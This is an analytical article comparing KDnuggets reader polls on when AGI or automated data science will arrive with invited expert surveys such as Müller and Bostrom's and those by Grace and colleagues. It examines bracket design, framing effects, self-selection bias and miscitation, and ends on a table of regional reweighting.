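# Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro's KDnuggets polls compared with expert surveys on AGI timelines

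## What the KDnuggets polls asked and found, and how others quoted them

KDnuggets is a data science website and newsletter founded by the computer scientist Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, who ran it until the end of 2021. For two decades the site polled its visitors on their tools, their salaries and, occasionally, the future of machines. In January 2018 it published a poll on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, would arrive. More than 1,200 people voted, and two thirds of them expected AGI within 50 years. Meanwhile, academics were putting similar questions to AI researchers, whom they picked in advance and wrote to directly. How closely the two sets of answers agree depends a good deal on who answered and how they understood the question.

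KDnuggets began as a mailing list for specialists. In 1989 Piatetsky-Shapiro, then at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of an American telephone company, organised the first workshop on "knowledge discovery in databases", which the business press came to call data mining. In an anniversary interview with KDnuggets (2023), he recalled sending the first newsletter in 1993 to about 50 researchers from that year's workshop. The website followed in 1997. According to his KDnuggets biography, *Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro*, he also chaired SIGKDD, the field's professional association, from 2005 to 2009.

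The readership changed as it grew. Piatetsky-Shapiro said the site first served researchers, and later practitioners and people starting out in data science. INFORMS's *Profile KDnuggets Serves Analytics and Big Data Fields* reported over 770,000 unique visitors in 2013, and in Analytics Vidhya's *Interview with Data Scientist- Gregory Piatetsky Shapiro* in October 2015, he put the figure at just over 200,000 a month. So although an expert wrote the poll questions, the respondents were whoever happened to be reading the site.

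For each poll, KDnuggets posted a question with a fixed list of answers, and any visitor could vote. The editors later published the totals with a short commentary and a few readers' remarks. In 2000, each poll typically ran for about two weeks, and the subjects ranged from text-mining packages to whether Al Gore or George W. Bush should be president. The call to vote hardly changed over the years. In *When will demand for Data Scientists/Machine Learning experts begin to decline?* (2017), it reads "Please vote and we will analyze and report the results." Some later polls also asked about region, employer or experience.

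A KDnuggets poll is a reader poll, meaning that any visitor to the site can vote. An invited survey goes to a list of people, so its response rate is known. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Nobody can calculate a response rate for a KDnuggets poll, and the readers who vote may think differently from those who don't (self-selection bias).

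### The 2018 poll on AGI

KDnuggets asked when AGI would be reached and offered six answers. The first two columns below give the published result. The other two divide each share by the number of years the answer covers.

| Answer | Share of votes | Years covered | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or less | 22.5% | 10 | 2.25% |
| 11–20 years | 20.1% | 10 | 2.01% |
| 21–50 years | 23.9% | 30 | 0.80% |
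| 51–100 years | 14.3% | 50 | 0.29% |
| More than 100 years | 7.5% | no limit | – |
| Never | 11.7% | – | – |

The 67% in KDnuggets' write-up is the sum of the first three rows, 66.5% before rounding. KDnuggets also said that "21 to 50 years" was both the most common answer and the median, and that this was in line with what other experts predicted.

"21 to 50 years" came first only because KDnuggets gave it a wider range than the two answers before it, thirty years against ten for each. Per year covered, it drew about a third as many votes as "10 years or less". If every answer had covered one decade, the first decade would almost certainly have won. A later decade could have beaten it only if nearly everyone who chose "21 to 50 years" had the same ten years in mind. Even with the wider range, "21 to 50 years" led by only 1.4 percentage points, or roughly 17 votes in 1,200.

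The median is more reliable than the "most common answer". Some 42.6% of the votes went to 20 years or less and 66.5% to 50 years or less, so the median falls between 20 and 50 years however the brackets are drawn. The votes are most concentrated in the first ten years and thin out after that, so anyone who remembers only the "most common answer" will wrongly picture them clustered around the middle of the century.

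Of the voters, 33% came from the US and Canada, 32% from Europe, 23% from Asia, 4.4% from Latin America, 3.9% from Africa and the Middle East, and 3.1% from Australia and New Zealand. North Americans and Europeans gave similar answers. Asian voters expected AGI sooner, with 60% choosing 20 years or less and a median in the 11-to-20-year range. If the 23% and 60% figures are both right, about 37% of the other voters chose 20 years or less, so the Asian vote raised the overall share by about five points. A different mix of visitors that month would have changed the overall share, though probably not the median bracket.

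KDnuggets gave a clear definition of AGI, clearer than in its other polls on the subject, and noted that the technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence that might follow AGI, was "a separate question". But both reader comments it chose to print were about the singularity. Amit Sheth doubted that anyone reading would live to see it. A reader signing as trylks argued that the obstacle was economic, because Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small paid tasks, can already do whatever a human can and earns more than a project to build a singularity would. Two comments are weak evidence, but some voters may well have been predicting the date of the singularity rather than of AGI.

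### The 2009 poll on the singularity

Eight years earlier KDnuggets had put the singularity to its readers directly. The introduction to KDnuggets' *Singularity* (2009) explained that some scientists worried about machines becoming smarter than humans and wanted limits on AI research, while others thought that superintelligent AI would help people. Then came four answers, and 144 votes:

- It won't happen, and machines will never become smarter than humans: 60 votes (42%).
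- It will happen and we can't control it, since a worldwide ban on AI research is impossible: 63 votes (44%).
- It will be good, and the machines will be our friends: 15 votes (10%).
- It will be bad, and governments should ban some AI research now: 6 votes (4%).

KDnuggets' newsletter item *Poll Results* (2009) described the voters as "almost equally split", at about 40% each, but this applies only to the two most popular answers. Believers outnumbered doubters, since three of the four answers assume that machines will overtake people, and those three together drew 84 votes, or 58%.

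In 2009, 42% of voters said "won't happen", compared with 11.7% who said "never" in 2018. The gap is too wide for chance alone to explain, even with only 144 voters, but it doesn't show that doubt collapsed, because the questions differ in almost every way that could matter. The 2009 answers included no dates, so someone who thought smarter machines were three centuries off had to choose between "won't happen" and an answer that sounded more pressing. In 2018 that person could choose "more than 100 years", as 7.5% did.

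The earlier answers also combined separate claims. Voters could say that machines would become smarter than humans only by adding that they would be friendly, dangerous enough to justify a ban, or beyond control. Someone who expected them to be a manageable nuisance had no suitable option and may have chosen an inaccurate one or not voted. Becoming "smarter than humans", presented with the word "singularity" and below a warning from scientists, is also a stranger prediction to endorse than performing any intellectual task a person can. Some of the thirty points may reflect a real change of mind among data scientists, but there is no way to say how many.

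### The polls on automating data science

KDnuggets asked one question about its readers' own jobs twice, in nearly the same words. In May 2015, 255 people voted in KDnuggets' *When will most expert-level Predictive Analytics/Data Science tasks be automated?* Of them, 130 expected it within 10 years or thought it had already happened, and 125 did not. KDnuggets' write-up, *Data Scientists Automated and Unemployed by 2025?*, describes that 51% as a "majority", but it would not have been one if three of those voters had switched sides. Another 48 people (18.8%) said never and 16 said more than 50 years, together a quarter of the vote.

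The most common answer was 5 to 10 years, with 28% of the votes. That is 5.6% for each year the bracket covers, more than for any other bracket with both a start and an end, so the votes were concentrated there even after adjusting for bracket width. The same was not true of "21 to 50 years" in the AGI poll.

KDnuggets had not defined "expert-level", so it is unclear what the clustered answers referred to, and three readers objected. Brian Stamper drily proposed letting the poll supply the definition, so that if the winning answer was 5 to 10 years, expert-level tasks were whatever software would take over in 5 to 10 years. Katharina Morik made a more basic objection. She argued that expert work is by nature the part above what software can already do, so each advance raises the expert level and software never reaches it. Thomas Dinsmore thought that software had already taken over some data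 science tasks and would never take over others, and that the answer depended entirely on what "expert-level" meant.

Piatetsky-Shapiro replied beneath the results, suggesting that "expert-level" mean whatever PhD-level data scientists did now, and adding that some of them had no PhD. He thought the results still stood. The word "now" addresses Morik's point because it fixes the standard at 2015. But he offered the definition after the vote, and nobody can tell how many of the 255 voters had anything like it in mind.

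The write-up's headline also mentions unemployment, which the poll question did not ask about. In 2021, KDnuggets did ask about demand for data scientists over the coming decade, and about 70% of voters expected it to rise, according to the summary in its poll index.

KDnuggets repeated the poll in February and March 2020, with 636 participants. By then AutoML (automated machine learning), software that builds and tunes predictive models with little human help, was in fairly wide use, and KDnuggets also asked participants how many AutoML projects they had done. KDnuggets' *When Will AutoML replace Data Scientists?* (2020) reported that 58% expected automation within 10 years and that the median was 8 to 9 years. KDnuggets called it the same question as in 2015, though the wording had changed slightly, from "predictive analytics" to "machine learning".

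| When | 2015, all voters | 2020, no AutoML projects | 2020, one or more | 2020, two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.1% | 7.2% | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| 1–2 years | 3.9% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| 2–5 years | 14% | 18.9% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| 5–10 years | 28% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| 10–20 years | 16% | 14.7% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| 20–50 years | 7.8% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Over 50 years | 6.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
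| Never | 18.8% | 16.2% | 19.1% | 20.4% |

KDnuggets was half right to conclude that people with AutoML experience were "more positive" about it. The share expecting automation within 10 years was about the same regardless of experience, at 57% among those who had never tried AutoML, 59% among those who had, and 58% among those with two or more projects. Experienced voters were more likely to think the software was already at expert level, but also more likely to think it never would be. The most experienced group had only about 200 people, so gaps of four or five points could easily be noise.

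Two figures in KDnuggets' commentary also don't match its table. For people with no AutoML experience, the commentary gives 17.6% for "never", but the table has 16.2%. It gives 49% for "5 or more years", but the table's rows add up to 53%. Both figures in the commentary match the shares for all 636 participants, so someone probably copied the overall shares into a sentence about one group. The mistake makes the two groups look more alike than they were.

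The editors' headline question in 2020 was whether AI would "always be 5-10 years away", and the poll dates give that idea some support. The 2015 median was early 2025, just short of ten years away. The 2020 median was 2028 or 2029, so the expected date had slipped by three or four years in five years. The ten years of the original forecast ended in May 2025, but there is no clean way to score it because the meaning of "expert-level" was never settled.

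Asian voters gave earlier dates than others in 2015, 2018 and 2020. In 2020, 73% of them expected automation within 10 years, compared with 57% of Europeans and 53% of North Americans. Only about 40 Asians voted in 2015, too few to conclude much from that poll alone, but the same result in three polls in a row is stronger evidence. We can't tell from the votes whether Asian data scientists in general are more optimistic, or only those who read an English-language site based in Boston.

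### How others quoted the figures

The 2015 poll is the one that others quoted. Dataversity, a trade publisher on data management, used it in an article arguing that software would not make data scientists obsolete. The writer named the KDnuggets post and kept its two main numbers, 51% and about 25%, but wrote that the 51% believed in "the full automation of Data Science". KDnuggets had asked about *most* expert-level *tasks*, which leaves the rest to people, so a voter could expect that and still reject full automation. In the summary line of its own write-up, KDnuggets had already dropped "most" and "tasks", writing that voters expected "expert-level Data Science to be automated". Dataversity's writer then dropped "expert-level" as well.

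The Dataversity writer also shifted the deadline, calling the results "recent" in an article previewing the trends of 2018 and placing the change "within the next 10 years". Readers at the time would have taken that to mean 2028, but the voters had meant 2025. The writer left out the poll's date and the number of votes (255), and called the voters "respondents", which doesn't tell readers that they were visitors to a website.

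Bill Vorhies, the editorial director of Data Science Central, another site for the profession, seems to have cited the poll more loosely. His article, *Data Scientists Automated and Unemployed by 2025!*, has the same title as the KDnuggets post, but with an exclamation mark instead of a question mark. He opened with "a recent poll" on whether software would replace data scientists, and said the "consensus answer" was the one in his title. He did not name the poll, link to it or give any figures, and the question he quoted is not the one KDnuggets asked. The matching titles make it fairly safe to infer that he meant the KDnuggets poll. If he did, he presented a 130-to-125 vote about tasks as a consensus about unemployment.

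The 2018 AGI figure seems to have been cited rarely, if at all. Searches of the web, news sites, PubMed and preprint servers in December 2026 found no paper, book or press article that cites the 67%, so there was no citation to check for the sample, the date or the mention of readers. Such searches miss some sources, especially books, so a few citations may exist. Specialists in AI forecasting do not appear to have used the poll. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue maintained by the research group AI Impacts, lists 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI in its January 2024 version, none of them a KDnuggets poll.

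The catalogue omits the KDnuggets poll, perhaps because the compilers never came across it. With 1,200 votes, it would have been the second-largest entry. High standards do not explain the omission, since the catalogue includes Robin Hanson's informal questioning of about ten experts and a 2007 survey of 888 people about whom the compilers could establish only that they were acquaintances of an AGI enthusiast.

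## How the expert surveys were run and what they found

Surveys of expert opinion on human-level AI go back at least to the 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions several small surveys that preceded its own. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists in 1972. At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% chose "never". In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at another conference. The median date they gave for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

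### Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13

Vincent Müller and Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a larger and more varied sample, so they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups.

| Group | Who they were | When asked | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
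| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| All | | | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

Each person received an email with a unique link, a reminder after ten days and a final one ten days later. The form accepted answers only through those links, so outsiders had little chance of voting. The Greek association was an exception, because Müller and Bostrom could reach its members only through a mailing list and couldn't tell who had replied. A few people belonged to more than one group and answered once but counted in each, so the 170 answers probably came from slightly fewer than 170 people.

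Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because they thought existing labels, including "singularity", would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. One of the four groups they surveyed had come to Oxford for AGI events. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They later thought they should have explained "most" in their phrase "most human professions". It could mean most existing professions or the professions most people work in, and machines might manage one of these years before the other.

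The survey first asked which research approaches might lead to HLMI, partly to make respondents think about the problem before they gave a date. It then asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing. For each probability, they could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

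Participants at the AGI conferences strongly influenced the middle figure, 2040, because they gave 72 of the 170 answers and their own median was also 2040. The other groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. For established AI researchers, the TOP100 median of 2050 is the better figure to quote, although it comes from only 29 people.

The mean of the 50% answers was 2081, more than forty years later than the median. A few very distant dates are enough to produce this gap. Respondents couldn't choose a year before 2012, but they could choose one nearly three thousand years after it. If one person in a group of 163 answers 3000 instead of 2045, the mean rises by almost six years and the median doesn't change.

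The 163 are the people who gave a year for the 50% question. Another seven ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages. Including them as very late answers would hardly change the median. Leaving out the "never" answers matters more for the 90% question, where 28 people (16.5%) ticked "never". If those 28 counted as later than any date, the median would probably be some years after 2075.

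Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to get well-founded predictions. They also pointed out that AI forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Their own overall median was 27 or 28 years ahead.

Müller and Bostrom's survey can look newer than it is. Its answers date from 2012 and 2013, when deep learning had only just begun to take over the field. A short version came out in 2014 and the full chapter in 2016, and the chapter appeared on a preprint server in August 2025.

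### The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed only researchers who published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML machine learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016 and took about 12 minutes. The team offered payment for completing it and showed each person a random selection of the questions.

Grace's team kept the term HLMI but made the definition harder to meet. Machines would have to accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", without human help. A machine that did most jobs as well as an ordinary worker would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, but not this one if it failed at a single task or cost more than the worker. The team noted that surveys with easier definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates.

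They also combined the answers differently. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. The team then worked in three steps:

1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve, F(t), gives the probability that HLMI arrives within t years. It came from the gamma family, which starts at zero and rises towards 100%, and they chose the version with the smallest squared distance from the three points.
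2. They averaged the curves of all n respondents at every year: (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
3. They read off the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%.

The result is an aggregate forecast, which differs slightly from the median of people's own 50% dates. Suppose three researchers put those dates at 10, 20 and 100 years, so the median is 20. At year 20, the first researcher might be 85% sure that HLMI has arrived, the second 50% and the third 5%. The average is 47%, so the aggregate forecast reaches 50% slightly after year 20. Very late answers have only a limited effect, because someone who expects HLMI in 500 years and someone who expects it in a million both add almost nothing to the curve this century. In a later wave, the team could therefore enter "never" as 100 million years, and the size of that number didn't affect their results.

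In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). Individual forecasts varied enormously. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, and those with one from North America within 74. Among the two countries with the most respondents, it was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many of those who had graduated in Asia were by then working or studying elsewhere, so where they were based is unlikely to explain the difference. Seniority and citation counts didn't predict respondents' forecasts.

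A smaller group answered a question about jobs instead. The team defined full automation of labor as the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 122 years, by 2138.

### Two framing effects

That gap of 77 years is hard to justify. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The gap looks like a framing effect, in which wording alone changes people's answers to questions that mean the same or nearly the same thing. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent had to reconcile the conflicting answers.

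The questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for full automation, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may make automation seem further off than thinking about "tasks" in general. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that some people read "automation" as machines actually replacing workers, although the instructions told them to think about feasibility. Grace and colleagues didn't know which explanation was right.

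The same researchers tried a third approach in 2023, asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level while they had worked in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. The direct questions gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation, so the task-based HLMI estimate fits better with what respondents said about their own work. This is only a rough check, because nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

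The other framing effect comes from the way people express a probability. Half of the respondents estimated when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The last figure should have been 50, but the team kept an old mistake so that the survey waves would match.) Someone who thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

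In 2023, the fixed-probability version of the question put the 50% date 17 years away, while the fixed-year version put it 34 years away. The survey team couldn't say which was more accurate and gave them equal weight. Their published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between 2040 and 2057, and depends partly on the decision to split the sample in half.

Müller and Bostrom asked only the fixed-probabilities version of the question, which has produced earlier dates in every wave by Grace's team. They also used an easier definition than the 2016 survey, so the gap between their overall median of 2040 and the 2016 result doesn't mean that experts had become 21 years more pessimistic.

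### The 2022 and 2023 waves

Grace's team repeated the survey twice with almost the same questions. Other researchers had run a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, says those researchers changed too much of the wording, including the definition of HLMI, for a direct comparison.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | May–June | June–August | October |
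| Who was invited | 2015 authors at two conferences | A random half of 2021 authors at the same two | 2022 authors at five conferences and one journal |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Answered | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
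| Full automation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on full automation | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Most of these figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a peer-reviewed article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues that appeared in October 2025 and covers both later waves. Each date is based on fewer answers than the headline sample of 2,778 suggests, because each person saw only some of the questions. The full-automation dates are based on especially few answers in 2016 and 2022, so the changes from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116 may be partly noise.

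When Grace (2022) first reported the second wave, she gave 2059 as the expected date for HLMI. The team later changed this to 2060 after improving their code and data cleaning. Grace also described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, since it had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date was only about two years earlier.

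Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time, and the obvious explanation is that they impressed researchers, though the survey can't prove it. The new sample also included authors from four more venues, but this doesn't explain the change, because their HLMI forecasts differed by about three months from those of authors from the two original conferences. The difference between question versions doesn't explain it either. The fixed-year version, which tends to produce later forecasts, gave 34 years, which was still below the previous year's combined figure of 37.

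Researchers changed their minds much less about specific abilities. Both waves included the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within ten years, which left less room for a large change. Still, the 13-year drop seems to reflect changed views about the field's long-term direction more than about its near-term progress.

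The regional difference also persisted in 2023, when respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the other respondents as a group.

A fourth wave exists, but its results don't seem to be public. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a forum post from July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for a more recent survey, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The AI Impacts blog published an FAQ on the survey's methods in October 2025, but searches in December 2026 found no published results. The latest published forecasts in this series therefore record what researchers thought in 2023, more than three years ago.

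### Expert opinion in 2026

The best source for more recent opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 and plans to run for three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) every month.

LEAP's experts are a broader group than Grace's. Of the 277 who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The other 157 were economists or research staff at policy think tanks. Most of these 157 don't build AI, though they may well be better at judging how it will affect the economy.

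The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote gives a different standard, "the top human performance".

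The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure is misleading without its condition, which is that AGI arrives this century. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, or about 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% some years later, perhaps in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but it shows that the panel doesn't consider AGI more likely than not by 2050.

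Asking what panelists will agree on adds a further complication. A panelist might expect AGI in 2045 but think that colleagues will take another five years to admit it. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised an earlier report after criticism of a similar question.

LEAP's date of 2050, compared with 2047 in Grace's 2023 survey, doesn't show that experts have become more cautious, because LEAP surveyed different people, left out physical work and added the condition about agreement. LEAP's repeated questions are a better guide to how opinion is changing, because they go to the same people. In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered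 both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Even the 2026 answers may have dated quickly. The institute also asked about a benchmark from the organisation METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

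## Who answered, and how far that could bend the results

Researchers and KDnuggets readers could choose whether to answer, and that choice could bias both the expert surveys and the polls. The expert survey organisers had lists of the people they had invited, so they could check who hadn't replied, but KDnuggets had no such list.

### Why 1,200 votes don't settle it

If KDnuggets had drawn 1,200 readers at random, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.8 percentage points either way. That margin covers only chance. If readers who expect AGI soon find the question more interesting and so vote more often, the poll would overstate their share, and collecting more votes in the same way wouldn't correct this.

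Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the size of such an error:

error = correlation between answering and opinion × √((N − n) / n) × standard deviation of opinion

Here N is the number of people in the population and n the number who answered. In a random sample the correlation is zero on average. The standard deviation measures how divided people are, and is 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question. The formula is exact for any sample, provided people report their opinions truthfully.

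Suppose KDnuggets has 500,000 readers, half of them expect AGI within 50 years, 1,200 vote, and the correlation between voting and holding that view is 0.01. The middle term is √(498,800 / 1,200), or about 20.4, so the error is 0.01 × 20.4 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points. The poll would show about 60% instead of the true 50%. By Meng's measure of effective sample size, those 1,200 votes are about as accurate as a random sample of 24 people.

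In this example, a correlation of 0.01 means that about 29 in every 10,000 believers vote, compared with 19 in every 10,000 doubters. Believers are therefore about one and a half times as likely to vote, which is easy to imagine for a poll about AGI. The correlation is small because so few readers vote. Even if every voter were on the same side, it would be only about 0.05.

The figure of 500,000 is a guess at how many people could have voted. SuperDataScience's *Insights from the Co-Founder of KDNuggets* (2018) put the site's traffic at 500,000 visitors a month, and Piatetsky (2018), in *Top Stories of 2018*, counted 5.6 million visitors that year. Far fewer may have seen the AGI poll. The exact number matters less than the formula might suggest. If believers are one and a half times as likely to vote as others, an evenly split readership produces a 60% result whether 50,000 or 500,000 people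 saw the poll. Ten times as many votes in the same proportions would still give 60%, but with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation that size, a survey of 2.3 million people's voting intentions would predict the result no better than a random sample of about 400. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed Trump's actual share of the vote. Nobody can estimate it from the sample alone, since everyone in the sample answered. The same calculation will never be possible for the AGI poll, because even the arrival of AGI wouldn't reveal what the readers who didn't vote had expected.

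We can still work out how much bias would change the poll's main findings. Two thirds of voters expected AGI within 50 years. The true share among readers would be below half only if people who expected it were about twice as likely to vote as people who didn't. A smaller bias in the other direction would change the median. The true median would be below 20 years if readers who gave later dates, or said "never", were about 1.35 times as likely to vote as the rest.

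### What KDnuggets acknowledged

KDnuggets knew about this kind of problem. In its November 2016 article *Trump, Failure of Prediction, and Lessons for Data Scientists*, it told readers to examine the quality of their data, because the election polls had not reached all likely voters.

On the voting page for its 2018 annual poll on data science software, KDnuggets (2018) also acknowledged that several past polls had "suffered from excessive voting from some vendors". Vendors were allowed to ask their customers to vote, but not to use bots or send people a link that voted for a single product. KDnuggets made voters verify an email address and promised to remove irregular votes and publish anonymised voting records. KDnuggets (2019) repeated the warning on the next year's page.

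Results for the software company RapidMiner show how much a campaign might matter. KDnuggets' *New Leader, Trends, and Surprises in Analytics, Data Science, Machine Learning Software* (2017) said that many vendors had encouraged their users to vote. KDnuggets considered this fair because all vendors had the same opportunity, and it saw no bot voting that year. Its *Python eats away at R* (2018) reported that only one vendor, RapidMiner, campaigned very actively in 2018, and that RapidMiner's share of voters rose from 31.9% to 52.7%. The share of KNIME, a rival product whose makers seem not to have campaigned that year, fell from 21.0% to 12.3%.

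Chance can't explain RapidMiner's 21-point jump in a poll of about 2,000 people. Its founder, Ingo Mierswa, told KDnuggets that the company had emailed people who had used its product in the past year, as it had before, but got a much better response this time. He also said that the number of active users had grown by 300%, so some of the rise may have been real. KDnuggets had already removed about 260 people who named only one tool, most of them RapidMiner users, and recalculated the 2017 figure in the same way, but the jump remained. KDnuggets (2019) again suggested, in the following year's results, that some products had lost share because their vendors hadn't campaigned.

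There is no evidence that anything similar happened in the AGI poll. No vendor had an obvious reason to email its customers about the date of AGI, and KDnuggets reported no bots or irregular votes. But its write-up doesn't warn about sampling, and it describes the result as what "67% of KDnuggets readers think", although the figure covers only those who voted. It gives voters' regions but not their experience or jobs. KDnuggets's poll index has separate voting pages for many other polls but not for this one, so it is unclear whether voters had to verify an email address.

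### Experience and region

Two KDnuggets polls from the previous six months did ask about experience. In the first, whose results came out in July 2017, 59% of 588 voters thought that AI and automation would make society better and 14% thought they would make it worse, according to KDnuggets' *Optimism about AI improving society is high*. More than 60% of people with under four years' experience of developing AI or similar systems were optimistic, but optimism was significantly lower among those with four years or more. KDnuggets asked whether the public should listen more to the experts, and drew a comparison with early warnings about climate change.

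Experienced developers might be gloomier because they expect powerful AI sooner or because they have seen too many systems fail, so it is hard to infer anything about AGI dates from their answers. The second poll is more useful because voters at least estimated a date. In KDnuggets' *When Will Demand for Data Scientists/Machine Learning Experts Peak?*, published in November 2017, nearly 1,200 voters predicted when demand for their profession would begin to decline. The most common answer was 4 to 6 years, and the median was 8 to 9 years.

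Piatetsky-Shapiro was surprised that the answers followed a similar pattern at every level of experience, with a main peak between 4 and 10 years and a smaller one at 25 years or more. The answers also varied little by region or type of employer. He suggested that people may be optimists or pessimists by nature, and that polls on such questions should measure this trait separately.

The pattern was somewhat less uniform than that. Among people with more than 16 years' experience, over 35% expected demand for data scientists to last at least 25 years, while in each region the share was between 18% and 20%. It's also unclear how the idea would apply to AGI. An "optimist" in this poll expects data scientists to remain in demand for decades, quite possibly because they think automation will be slow, so they might well give a late date for AGI.

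The November poll is probably the best guide to who voted on AGI, because it came out two months earlier and drew about the same number of votes. About 60% of its voters had two years' experience or less, 62% worked in industry, 19.5% were students and 9.2% were researchers. If the AGI poll attracted a similar crowd, about 110 of its voters were researchers, and few of those are likely to have published at the conferences that Grace's team used. More experienced KDnuggets readers might not have given very different dates, though. In the 2020 poll on automating data science, experience with the software made almost no difference to the share who expected automation within ten years.

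Region is easier to test because KDnuggets published separate results for Asia. If we keep the share expecting AGI within 20 years at 60% for Asian voters and 37% for the others, we can calculate the overall result for a different mix of voters. The table does this using the Asian share of respondents in three other KDnuggets polls and in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, where 68 of the 211 people in the regional comparison took their first degree in Asia.

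| Where the Asian share comes from | Asian share | AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| KDnuggets software poll, May 2017 | 10% | 40% |
| KDnuggets poll on demand, November 2017 | 16% | 41% |
| KDnuggets poll on society, July 2017 | 19% | 42% |
| The AGI poll itself | 23% | 43% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 32% | 45% |

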